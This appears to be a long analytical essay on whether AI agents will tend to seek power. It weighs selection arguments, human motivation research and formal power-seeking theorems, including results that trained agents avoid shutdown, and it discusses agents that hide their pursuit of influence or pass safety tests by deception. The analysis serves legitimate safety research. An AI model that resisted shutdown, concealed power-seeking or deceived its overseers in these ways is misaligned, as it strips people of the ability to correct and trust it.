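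Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents with few scruples. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, and a rival might tell its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will imitate it. Agents that gain influence will do even better, since influence helps with almost any assignment. Companies that let such agents make decisions will take business from those that refuse. AI generations are also short, so a process that takes thousands of years in animals might take very little time.

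Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. He says that an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. The definition is so broad that an accounting program that put bookkeepers out of work could meet it without seeking power. His prediction about power therefore depends on two claims, that selection produces selfishness and that influence makes agents more successful.

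The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis for all this, helps to show where the disagreement lies. If copies are exact, the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies that each individual leaves and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The trait spreads if individuals that have it leave more copies than others.

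Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 AI agents seek power and 80 don't. Customers prefer the power-seekers' results, so each power-seeker leaves 1.5 copies on average, against 1 for each of the others. The share of power-seekers rises from 20 percent to 30 out of 110, or about 27 percent. Now suppose that developers delete half of the power-seekers before anyone copies them. The original 20 then leave an average of 0.75 copies each, and their share drops to 15 out of 95, or about 16 percent. With these figures, developers have to delete more than a third of the power-seekers to reduce their share.

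The equation works the same whether a jungle, a market or a breeder determines what gets copied. Boudry and Friederich build their reply on this point. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. It has produced many meek and obedient animals because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. AI systems are currently domesticated in the biologist's sense, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release.

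Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and Boudry and Friederich note that an army could do the same with AI. They claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want. In a market, what the breeders want depends on customers and regulators, and competition can make products safer. For example, airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer over time. Hendrycks accepts that competition can have this effect.

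The comparison with airlines works only if customers can see the danger. Plane crashes are widely reported, but an agent that quietly gains influence may look like one that is doing its job well. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI systems are opaque even to their engineers, but reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. They add that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous. But breeders could learn of the poison when people fell ill, and the potatoes weren't trying to hide it, as an AI agent might try to hide its pursuit of influence.

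Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without their control. They think AI development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their main objection to the comparison with farm animals, that breeders selected for traits like milk and fur that don't affect how easy an animal is to control. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets people stay in control.

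Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But in the Human Progress essay he describes a chess program's goal as short-sighted and limited to one game, which makes it a poor guide to agents that act in the wider world. He has a better answer to one of their examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and produce successors. Boudry points out that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents produce successors.

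Müller and colleagues also object that AI has many breeders. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may select for whatever keeps users engaged, and criminals may select for skill at attack. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders, that different breeders select in different directions, and that any resulting harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. This is a fair point about what to call the process, but Hendrycks's argument doesn't depend on blind selection. It holds as long as customers reward results without seeing how an agent got them, and want similar enough things that influence helps with most of them.

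All sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without human control would be dangerous. Boudry calls this "going feral", expects it to happen eventually and would ban self-replicating agents. He doubts that such agents would threaten humanity's survival, and compares them with computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades without a catastrophe. In *What Does AI Want?*, written after Müller and colleagues replied to him, he argues that a language model in use has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because successful deception doesn't lead to more copies of it. His argument would no longer hold if developers kept the models that passed their safety tests and some had passed by deception.

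Boudry and Friederich considered this possibility and objected that a system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide its selfishness, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is correct, but an agent could begin to seek power without inheriting the tendency from earlier systems. It might work out that power would help with its task, or its training might have rewarded it for acquiring resources. Boudry and Friederich treat instrumental convergence as outside the scope of their paper, so their case against selfish machines doesn't rule out either possibility.

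## The case for power as a learned or reasoned means

People could come to want power without inheriting a drive for it. The surgeon may have joined a committee as a junior doctor, found that her patients got better equipment afterwards, and kept joining committees without thinking much about why. She would then have learned the habit from rewards. Or she may have studied how the hospital works, seen who decides what, and made a plan to become head of department. Premise 3 holds only if habits and plans like these account for a good part of human power-seeking.

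Habits and plans lead to different behavior when circumstances change. Suppose the hospital takes away its committees' budgets. A surgeon who joined a committee as part of a plan that relied on its budget will resign when she reads the announcement, but a surgeon who joined out of habit will keep attending until enough pointless meetings have weakened the habit.

Psychologists test for this difference by making a reward worthless. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then fed them the pellets away from the lever and injected them with something that made them ill. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed much less afterwards. Pressing had never made them ill, so they seem to have been acting on what they expected to get. Rats that had earned 500 pellets kept pressing, apparently because the extra practice had made it a habit.

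The same effect is hard to produce in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people's actions more habitual. A few days of laboratory practice is far less than a thirty-year career, but the failures suggest that people often keep track of what their actions are for.

### Hobbes and the need for more

Thomas Hobbes gave an early account of the planning route in *Leviathan* (1651). He defined power as a person's present means of obtaining some future good, so riches, friends and reputation all count as power. In chapter 11 he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power".

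Hobbes thought people seek power because they want to be sure of satisfying their future desires as well as their present ones. Some hope for greater pleasures than they have had, but even people who would be content with moderate power can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they acquire more. His example is kings, who already have the most power and spend their efforts securing it through laws at home and wars abroad.

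Suppose a farmer needs 100 sacks of grain to get through the winter, and raiders may take half of whatever he stores. To be safe, he has to store 200. His neighbours can't tell whether he wants the extra grain to eat or to feed soldiers, so they store more too, and hire guards. Nobody wants more than 100 sacks for its own sake. Hobbes's reasoning therefore explains how people whose wants have a low limit, like many of those in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery survey, could still pursue much more than that limit.

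The explanation from planning works only where power helps to keep a person safe. In the foraging bands that Boehm described, a man who gathered power put himself in danger, because everyone else united against him. Hobbes also noticed that a love of ease makes people willing to obey a common ruler, who saves them the trouble of protecting themselves. A planner in a well-run country may do better to buy insurance than to seek office. Planning therefore explains why people seek power in some situations and avoid it in others, but doesn't support Hobbes's claim that all mankind wants ever more power.

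### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, traces people's values to crude inborn rewards and gives a detailed account of the habit route. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time this process, called credit assignment, creates a "shard", an influence on the person's decisions that becomes active in particular contexts, in this case around friends.

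*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* retells another of Pope and Turner's examples, about a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around looking for one, then to work out where one might be. Only the enjoyment of the taste needs to be inborn. The later steps involve some planning, so shard theory doesn't treat people as acting only on reflex. An adult has many shards, and each favours plans that lead to the kind of thing that once brought rewards. When several are active, they compete, and the person adopts a plan with enough support among them.

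The theory would fail if the brain didn't do something like reinforcement learning, and it would be largely wrong if genes specified most human motives in detail. Byrnes's Approval Reward is a middle case, in which a great deal of learning builds on an inborn reward more elaborate than a taste for sugar.

Shard theory is also hard to test on any one person. Two people with different reward histories should have different shards, but because nobody has a full record of anyone's rewards, it is easy to invent a history that would explain a given ambition. The theory makes a clearer prediction about steps that are useful for many purposes, because almost any reward history should strengthen them.

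### One step that pays in five tasks

Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman moves to a new town and has to learn how to do five things there: get food, rent a room, repair her bicycle, visit her family and give a party. For each of them she first earns some money and then takes a step specific to the task, such as going to the market or phoning a landlord. Let *s* be the strength of her tendency to take a step, from 0 to 1. Whenever she succeeds at a task, her brain strengthens each step that led to the success by a fifth of the distance remaining to 1:

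new *s* = *s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*)

A step that starts at 0 and has led to *n* successes then has a strength of 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. After she has done each task twice, the strengths are:

| Step | Successes it led to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 10 | 0.89 |
| Going to the market | 2 | 0.36 |
| Phoning a landlord | 2 | 0.36 |
| Going to the bicycle shop | 2 | 0.36 |
| Booking a train | 2 | 0.36 |
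| Inviting friends | 2 | 0.36 |

Now she falls ill and needs medicine, which she has never had to buy. If her chance of trying each step is proportional to its strength, she has a 33 percent chance of starting by earning money and a 13 percent chance of starting with each of the other steps. Earning money is her most likely first step because it was useful in every earlier task. She hasn't worked out that medicine costs money, and none of her inborn rewards involves money. A machine that learned by the same rule from the same tasks would also be most likely to start by earning money.

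For this to happen, credit has to reach early steps, and the woman may earn her money weeks before the party. Suppose credit shrinks by a tenth for each step between an action and its reward, and that earning money comes five steps before the reward. After ten successes, the strength of earning money would be about 0.53, still higher than that of the final steps. If credit instead shrank by half for each step, the strength would be only about 0.03, and the learner would get good at final steps without ever developing a habit of preparing.

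The habit also has to carry over to new tasks. Shards are active in particular contexts. If her brain kept a separate score for each task, earning money would have a strength of 0.36 in each of the five familiar tasks and zero in the new one. The habit will carry over if her brain treats the situations as similar, for instance because each involves a stranger who has something she needs. A pharmacist fits that description, but an old friend who has stopped speaking to her does not, and offering the friend money might make things worse.

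People have an unusually good chance to learn a broad habit of seeking money, since it helps with so many different tasks. Most people have much less chance to learn to seek authority over others. A child who orders other children about often finds that they ignore her or stop playing with her, and many adults never manage anyone. This may be one reason why the desire for power varies so much more between people than the desire for respect, whose benefits even a small child can see.

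### When a means becomes an end

Learners can overcome the problem of delay by coming to find the means itself rewarding. In experiments that John Wolfe published in 1936, chimpanzees learned to work for tokens that they could put into a machine to get food. Once the tokens had become rewarding, getting one could immediately reinforce whatever behavior had led to it, even if the food came later. In the same way, a payslip can reward a person for work long before she spends the money.

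John Stuart Mill described the human version in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and has value only because of what it buys. Yet people often come to want money for itself. The desire to have it can be stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing even as people lose interest in the things it would buy.

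Mill said much the same of power and fame, except that he thought both bring some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural, which money does not. But he thought their strongest attraction was how much they help people get everything else they want. Because people associate power with all their other desires, they come to desire it directly, and in some people that desire becomes stronger than any other. This is close to the example of the five tasks, in which every success strengthened the tendency to earn money.

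The psychologist Gordon Allport named this process "functional autonomy" in 1937. One of his examples is a sailor who came to love the sea while struggling to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker and has no need to go to sea, but he longs for it as much as ever. Allport argued that the need to earn a living explains how the man's love of the sea began, but no longer sustains it.

Allport's idea describes the change better than it explains it, since most habits fade when they stop being useful and he needed a reason why some don't. The banker may also still get something from the sea, such as solitude or the company of old friends, in which case his love of it isn't fully independent of his other wants. Still, something like functional autonomy can occur in very simple learners, including AI agents that collected more keys than there were chests to open.

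Stephen Lea and Paul Webley proposed a different explanation for the love of money in *Money as Tool, Money as Drug* (2006). Under their Tool Theory, people want money for what they can exchange it for. Under their Drug Theory, money acts like a drug, setting off responses that evolved for something else without providing the benefit they evolved to secure. Lea and Webley concluded that people do use money as a tool but that some facts don't fit the Tool Theory. For example, a tool for buying anything should make an ideal present, yet people often think it rude to give cash. People also tend to be pleased by a pay rise even when prices have risen just as fast.

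Lea and Webley thought money sets off two instincts, one for trade, which grew out of exchanging favours, and one for playing with objects. If they are right, a miser loves money because it happens to satisfy an inherited liking, not because a means has turned into an end. Money would then support premise 3 only to the extent that people use it as a tool, since a machine could use tools but would have no such instincts.

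The tool explanation seems to account for most of what people do with money. When German banknotes lost their value in 1923, people hurried to spend their wages the day they got them and turned to foreign currency and goods. If the notes had worked like a drug that still produced its effect, people would have kept wanting them. But the notes lost value too fast for anyone to miss, and in calmer times a liking for money beyond its usefulness could easily go unnoticed.

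### Paying to keep a decision

If power can become an end, some people should be willing to pay for it when it brings them nothing else. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested this with a game between a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to choose between two projects, one usually better for her and the other usually better for the agent. She can keep this right or hand it to the agent. Whoever ends up with it also chooses how likely the project is to succeed, and pays more for a better chance. The principal states in advance the lowest chance of success she would accept from the agent.

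In one of the ten versions, the principal gets 180 points if her preferred project succeeds, 140 if the agent's does and 100 if the project fails. A success chance of *e* percent costs the decider 0.01 × *e*² points. If she decides for herself, her best choice is 40 percent, which costs 16 points and gives her an average of

0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 − 16 = 116

If she hands over the decision to an agent who chooses 40 percent, she pays nothing and gets

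0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 100 = 116

A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore let the agent decide whenever he offered at least 40 percent. Suppose she demands 90 percent. At that level the agent's project would bring her 136 points on average, so she is turning down offers worth nearly 136 points to keep a decision worth 116. By this measure she gives up 20 points, or 17 percent of the 116, for the right to decide.

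She might have other reasons for demanding 90 percent, such as a dislike of risk or a concern for what the agent earns, so the second part of the experiment accounts for these. The experimenters turn each principal's choices into pairs of lotteries, one with the payments she would face if she kept control and one with those she would face if the agent only just met her demand. The lotteries also pay another participant, but nobody has a decision to keep or give away. She states the smallest certain sum she would accept in place of each lottery. If she values the lottery from handing over control more than the lottery from keeping it, the difference is how much she gave up to decide for herself.

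Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) replicated the experiment with 60 principals in Cologne, using the original instructions and software. The difference averaged 17.0 percent, compared with the 16.7 percent they report for the original. They also had 30 pairs of people play as principals who had to agree on every choice, and the average was 17.6 percent. In the 21 pairs where both members were content with how they had made decisions, the difference averaged 8.6 percent. In the other nine, where at least one member had felt excluded or had given up, it averaged 38.7 percent. Nine pairs is a small sample, but since the difference varied so much with how well the two people got on, it may measure frustration or confusion as well as a taste for deciding.

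Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the game in France and Japan to find out why principals paid to keep control. Principals again paid to keep it, on average between 13 and 25 percent depending on the country and the version of the game. In one version, a computer program took the agent's place, so keeping the decision could not give the principal power over another person or free her from someone else's control. French principals still gave up about 37 points to keep it, and Japanese principals gave up about 41.

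Another version of the game added a passive person whose earnings depended on the decision, whether the principal or the program made it. If people enjoyed power over others, they should have paid more to keep control in this version. French participants paid 6 points more and Japanese participants 9 points less, but neither change was statistically significant. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people were paying for "self-reliance", the wish to carry out their own decisions. They don't claim that people never want power over others, and they admit that the game is abstract and demanding.

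Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), used a much simpler task with 1,422 people. They found two lotteries that each participant liked equally, then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between them instead of having another person choose. About 54 percent would pay something, but 27 percent would pay to have the other person choose. On average, people valued choosing at 5 percent of what the lotteries were worth, far less than in Bartling and colleagues' game. When the alternative was a coin toss, the average fell by half. People therefore seem to have been paying partly to avoid having another person choose for them, a motive that Ferreira and colleagues did not find.

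Other experiments, such as Gomez-Martinez and Herz's, do find a taste for deciding what happens to others. Pikulina and Tergiman found that people valued power more when they determined someone's outcome directly, and that its value depended on how much discretion they had. According to *Allures of Power Data*, the record of Gidseg's experiments, 86 percent of participants showed a preference for power for its own sake on at least one test. People paid about the same for power whether or not the other player knew who had it. That counts against the idea that they wanted power only to be admired, although recognition from a stranger in a laboratory may not mean much.

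Economists call these preferences "intrinsic" because the payments in the experiment can't explain them, but the preferences could still be learned. Over their lives, people find that their own decisions suit them better than decisions others make for them. That could leave them with a strong habit of keeping control, which wouldn't weaken during a couple of hours in a laboratory where they don't see the results until the end. These experiments therefore can't show whether people inherit a taste for control or come to value it for its own sake after learning that it is useful.

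### Keeping options open

Computer scientists have a measure for how much an agent can influence its own future, which they call empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, give the usual definition, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions *A* and the states *S* that follow:

Empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*)

Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reveals about another, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If each action always leads to the same state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Someone whose key opens any of eight rooms has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, while someone whose key opens two has 1 bit. If a guard ignores the key and leads visitors to a room at random, the key-holder has zero bits, however many rooms there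 are, because nothing she does affects where she ends up.

Empowerment is close to power defined as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, except that it doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are worth having. An agent that can choose among eight storerooms, identical except for the numbers on their doors, has as much empowerment as one that can choose among eight careers.

Hayashi and Takahashi argue that an agent could seek power even when doing so brings no immediate reward. They imagine a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. An agent that cares only about that reward would have no preference, but an agent that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more options, which also gives it more chances to discover something valuable. Their argument is mathematical and concerns idealized agents,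 so it can't show whether people have such a motive.

For *Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game* (2023), Franziska Brändle and colleagues analysed data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects. Some objects are dead ends, while others can be combined into many more. Players tended to seek objects that would let them create further objects, and didn't just choose combinations that were likely to work.

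The effect disappeared in a version of the game that removed the objects' recognizable meanings. Players had evidently been using their general knowledge to guess which objects would be useful, much as the surgeon might guess which posts lead to others. This is good evidence that they reasoned about means, but weaker evidence that they wanted options for their own sake, because they presumably wanted to make a lot of objects, and versatile objects help with that.

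Some liking for influence appears very early in life. In 1972 John Watson and Craig Ramey gave eight-week-old babies a mobile that turned when they pressed their heads against a pillow. The babies learned to make it turn, and their mothers reported that they smiled and cooed at it. Babies whose mobiles turned regardless of what they did showed no such learning. An eight-week-old has had little time to discover that control is useful, so some pleasure in making things happen may be inborn. But it would take a great deal of learning to go from enjoying control over a toy to wanting control over a hospital.

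### Telling learning from inheritance

Inherited drives, learned habits and plans lead to different predictions about how people respond to change:

| Situation | Inherited drive for power | Learned habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new form of power appears | People want it if it sets off an old response | They want it once it has paid off, or if it resembles something that has | They want it as soon as they see what it is for |
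| A form of power stops being useful | They still want it | They lose interest gradually | They lose interest when they find out |
| People have had the same experiences | They differ if the drive differs in strength | They want power about equally | They differ if their goals do |

New forms of power can help to decide between the explanations if they earn no admiration. An inborn reward for approval could attach to almost anything that other people admire, so new forms of status don't help. Few people admire someone for having the administrator's password to an office computer system, but people see its uses at once and may guard it closely. The players of Little Alchemy 2 likewise pursued objects that existed only in the game. Planning explains such cases most easily.

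Evidence is mixed on whether people still want power once it stops being useful. Lammers and colleagues found that gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, as expected if many had wanted it as a means to autonomy. But the participants who paid to make pointless decisions show that some desire for control remains even when control earns nothing. Either an inherited drive or Allport's functional autonomy could explain this, so persistence alone can't show that a desire is inherited. A rapid loss of interest is more informative because it counts against both explanations.

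In a 1938 passage that Gomez-Martinez and Herz quote, Bertrand Russell suggested another way to tell whether someone wants power as a means or as an end. People who want it as a means start with some other aim, such as passing certain laws, and seek office to achieve it, while those who want it as an end choose their aims according to what will get them into office. A politician who adopts whatever programme looks most likely to win probably wants power as an end, though he may have learned to love office during a long career.

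Comparing people who have had the same experiences is harder, because no two people have lived quite the same life. In the experiments, some people paid for control and others facing identical choices paid to avoid it, but they had arrived with decades of different experience. Differences between countries suggest that upbringing matters. Freundt and Herz found in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* that people in nine countries commonly preferred to choose for themselves, but the strength of that preference varied starkly between countries. Heritability can't settle the matter, since genes could affect ambition by giving people talents that make it worthwhile.

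Close elections can provide a fairer comparison. Candidates who narrowly win are on average much like those who narrowly lose, but only the winners learn what office is like. If the winners wanted power more than the losers ten years later, even after leaving office, that would be strong evidence that the desire is learned. If both groups wanted it equally, an inherited drive or a habit settled early in life would look more likely. Researchers would need to measure the desire for power itself rather than whether candidates run again, because winners also have better opportunities to run.

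On present evidence, how much of a motive is inherited and how much is learned or reasoned depends on what people seek. They probably inherit a sensitivity to approval. The pursuit of money and other resources looks mostly learned or reasoned, because people quickly take up new forms of wealth and drop worthless ones. The desire to decide for other people is the hardest to explain. Most people who want to do this have practical reasons, and a minority also have a modest taste for it that could be inherited, learned or both.

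These explanations can all be true of the same ambition. People need an inborn reward to learn from, because without one they would have no reason to repeat one action more than another. They then learn to find other things rewarding, including things no gene could specify, such as a seat on an equipment committee, and they plan how to get them.

Premise 3 can be true even if inheritance plays a large part, as long as people would still seek power without the inherited drive. Suppose the surgeon lost all interest in what anyone thought of her. She would no longer care about the title, but if she still wanted her patients to have better operations, she would have just as much reason to want control of the budget. If she lost every other concern as well, the budget would be of no use to her. A machine would likewise need a goal that power would help it achieve, along with either the foresight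 to see that power helps or a history of rewards for gaining power.

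## Whether minds made of heuristics will seek power

A machine rewarded for gaining power may have learned only narrow habits. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to do office work. The agent learns to ask for more computing time when a program runs slowly, to request access when it encounters a locked folder, and to finish quickly when a deadline is near. When two habits apply at once, the stronger one determines what the agent does. This agent will ask to open a locked folder, but it has no reason to collect passwords when it hasn't encountered one, and its habit of finishing quickly would cut short any plan that took months.

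Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this one of the strongest objections to the view that an AI system with the wrong goals would try to take control from people. If competing heuristics determine everything a system does, each of its goals matters only in some contexts, and the system may never pursue any of them without limit.

Their main reply is that highly capable agents will also plan. "Model-free" describes how reinforcement learning changes a network, and a network trained this way can still learn to predict the results of its actions. An agent that plans can see that power would be useful even if training never rewarded it for gaining any. They add that an agent unable to plan might seek power out of habit, since training keeps heuristics that worked and gaining power helps with many goals.

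The reply about planning is weaker than it seems, because an agent's ability to plan doesn't determine what it plans for. The office agent might work out a clever way into a locked folder and stop planning once the folder opened. Similarly, a surgeon can plan every minute of an operation without ever planning her career. The reply about useful habits is also incomplete. Training could reward an agent for getting extra computing time, but no company rewards one for taking over a government, so the habit would have to generalize from small gains to enormous ones.

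Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that heuristics may make an agent less drawn to extremes, although nobody has confirmed this in complex environments. They suggest research on AI that follows heuristics without planning, because such AI might reduce the danger of a takeover without being easier to misuse.

### One outcome against three

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung support the claim that gaining power is useful for many purposes by citing a theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021). Its lead author, Alex Turner, later helped propose shard theory.

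A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent stands between two doors. The left door leads to room A, where the agent stays for good. The right door leads to a lobby, from which it can enter room B, C or D and stay there. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw a reward for each room at random. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are behind the right door, so an agent patient enough to ignore the brief stop in the lobby will go right with probability 3/4.

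Suppose room A stands for being switched off, and the other rooms stand for things the agent could do while running. Three out of four randomly drawn goals then give the agent a reason to avoid the off switch, though none of them includes survival.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible sets of rewards:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

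Here V\* is the total future reward if the agent always chooses well, R(*s*) is the reward for its current state, and E is the average over possible rewards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later is worth relative to the same reward now. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of *k* rooms has an average reward of *k*/(*k* + 1). Room A therefore has a power of 1/2 and the lobby a power of 3/4.

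The theorem holds for any set of rewards, not only rewards spread evenly like this. Suppose the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, and no third action leads to either set. Then, of all the ways to assign the rewards to the states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other. For instance, rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 4 behind the right-hand door.

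The action that gives more power isn't always the better choice, even in models like this. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample, which we can picture as a northern corridor with one room of its own and a passage to an eastern corridor with two more. The agent can enter either corridor directly. Going north keeps all three rooms open and gives a power of 3/4, against 2/3 for going east. But if the best room is in the eastern corridor, the agent gets there sooner by going east, so going north is best only one time in three.

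The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees all of it and always acts optimally, and rewards depend on where the agent is, not on how it got there. The result also depends on γ, the weight the agent gives to future rewards. If γ is zero, the agent compares room A only with the lobby, and the two are equally likely to look better. Turner and colleagues said they were making no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

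An agent made of heuristics violates the assumption of optimal choice, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that many other ways of making decisions produce the same tendency. Their result applies to procedures that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the goal can redirect them from an option with few possibilities to one with many. Training can be a procedure of this kind. If a company could as easily train an agent to head for B, C or D as for A, three of the four possible agents would go right, even if each had only a habit of walking to its room. The result is therefore relevant to heuristics, but much depends on which targets developers choose, and they don't choose at random.

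### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take into account that training rules out many goals. They start with an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

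Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns one of the goals that fit its training, with each equally likely. They then put it in a situation unlike any it has met, where it can shut down or carry on. Training never tested how much the agent values anything it could reach from there, so swapping those values would not change how it behaved in training.

The agent can shut down only once, but it could return to some other places again and again. A goal therefore favours shutdown only if it gives shutdown a higher reward than any of these places. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of these places produces a goal that leads the agent to avoid shutdown. With *n* such places, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is again three in four when there are three places.

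A place counts only if the agent's expected visits to it, with later visits discounted, add up to more than one. If the agent arrives after *k* steps and then stays, the condition is

γ<sup>*k*−1</sup> / (1 − γ) > 1

With a discount factor of 0.5, only places one step away meet the condition, while with 0.9, places up to 22 steps away do. A far-sighted agent therefore has many more ways to end up with a goal that shutdown would frustrate.

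The least plausible assumption is that training picks at random among the goals that fit. Real training favours some goals over others, such as those that a network can represent simply. The proof also requires that training never included shutdown, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any it encountered in training. Developers could break the condition about shutdown by shutting agents down during training and rewarding them for allowing it.

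*The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that Krakovna and Kramar drop the assumption that the agent behaves optimally for a random reward but still assume that it acquires some goal, which is also an idealization. The paper cites Turner's own argument that trained agents don't optimize reward as a reason for caution in applying any of these theorems to such agents.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

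These theorems are about what would serve an agent's goals. Thorstad argues that the usefulness of power isn't enough to predict a catastrophe. Robbing a bank might be useful to him, for example, but his concern for fairness and other people would keep him from doing it. He argues that a catastrophe would also require many agents to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

On this view, even an agent that reliably goes through the right door may be harmless. It has put itself in a good position to achieve its goals, which could be to drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

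Thorstad also uses the counting method to argue against it. Suppose designers replace the shutdown room with "Dreamland", a group of connected rooms that the agent can never leave, where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine of the twelve rooms, the best room will be there three times in four, so the same reasoning implies that most agents will choose to count sheep. Either designers can remove the danger this easily, or a sensible agent will treat the nine similar rooms as one. But if rooms can be grouped by how much they matter to the agent, we can't predict its choice just by counting them.

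One answer is that the outside world contains differences that matter to many goals, whereas the rooms of Dreamland don't. That seems right, and it supports the usefulness of resources better than counting alone does. But it requires some knowledge of which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorem was supposed to hold without that knowledge.

Thorstad also objects to the shuffling of rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffle the values he places on these four outcomes, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 arrangements. Yet nobody would conclude that he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and his ability to learn made most of those arrangements very unlikely. He expects reasonably good training to do the same for an intelligent agent.

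This objection works well against treating goals as random, but less well against the worry that training itself makes some bad goals likely. Thorstad discusses examples of this, including an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks that simple systems make such mistakes, but that language models understand what people want too well to repeat them on a large scale.

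Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation with GPT-4o, a chatbot from 2024. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave moral reasons. Thorstad said at the time that the model was far from the best, and it is now several generations old. The conversation is evidence against the idea that an AI would take every instruction literally. But the model only had to say what it would do. An agent in the middle of a long task might act differently, even if it could still explain why its action was wrong.

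### Power that cannot be ranked

Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it can predict much. He treats a position as more powerful if it lets an agent choose from a wider range of probabilities for what happens. The comparison is sometimes easy, as it is between survival and destruction. An agent that survives could usually get whatever would have happened after its destruction by doing nothing, and it also has other options. If its goals are drawn at random, it is therefore more likely to choose survival. If a position improves the agent's chances whatever it wants, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will run some risk to get it.

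But most choices involve giving something up. A version of Tarsney's proof can be set in the surgeon's hospital, where four candidates apply for a post and she can take one of two seats on the appointments committee. In the first seat, she eliminates one candidate, and the committee draws lots among the other three. In the second, she gives one candidate three tickets in the draw, and the others get one each.

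| Seat | Chance of keeping out a candidate she dreads | Chance of appointing the only one she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes out one candidate | 100% | 33% |
| Gives one candidate three tickets | 83% | 50% |

She should take the first seat if she dreads one candidate and the second if she wants only one. An observer who doesn't know how she feels about the candidates can't tell which seat she will prefer, even after deciding that one has "more power". Tarsney proves that any complete ranking by power has this problem when we know almost nothing about the agents' goals.

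Absolute power is the important exception. If a third seat let the surgeon appoint anyone she liked, she would want it in either case. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict much more about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power than about agents surrounded by rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things they value. No person has ever had a good chance of nearly absolute power, so human behaviour is a poor guide to what agents with that chance would do.

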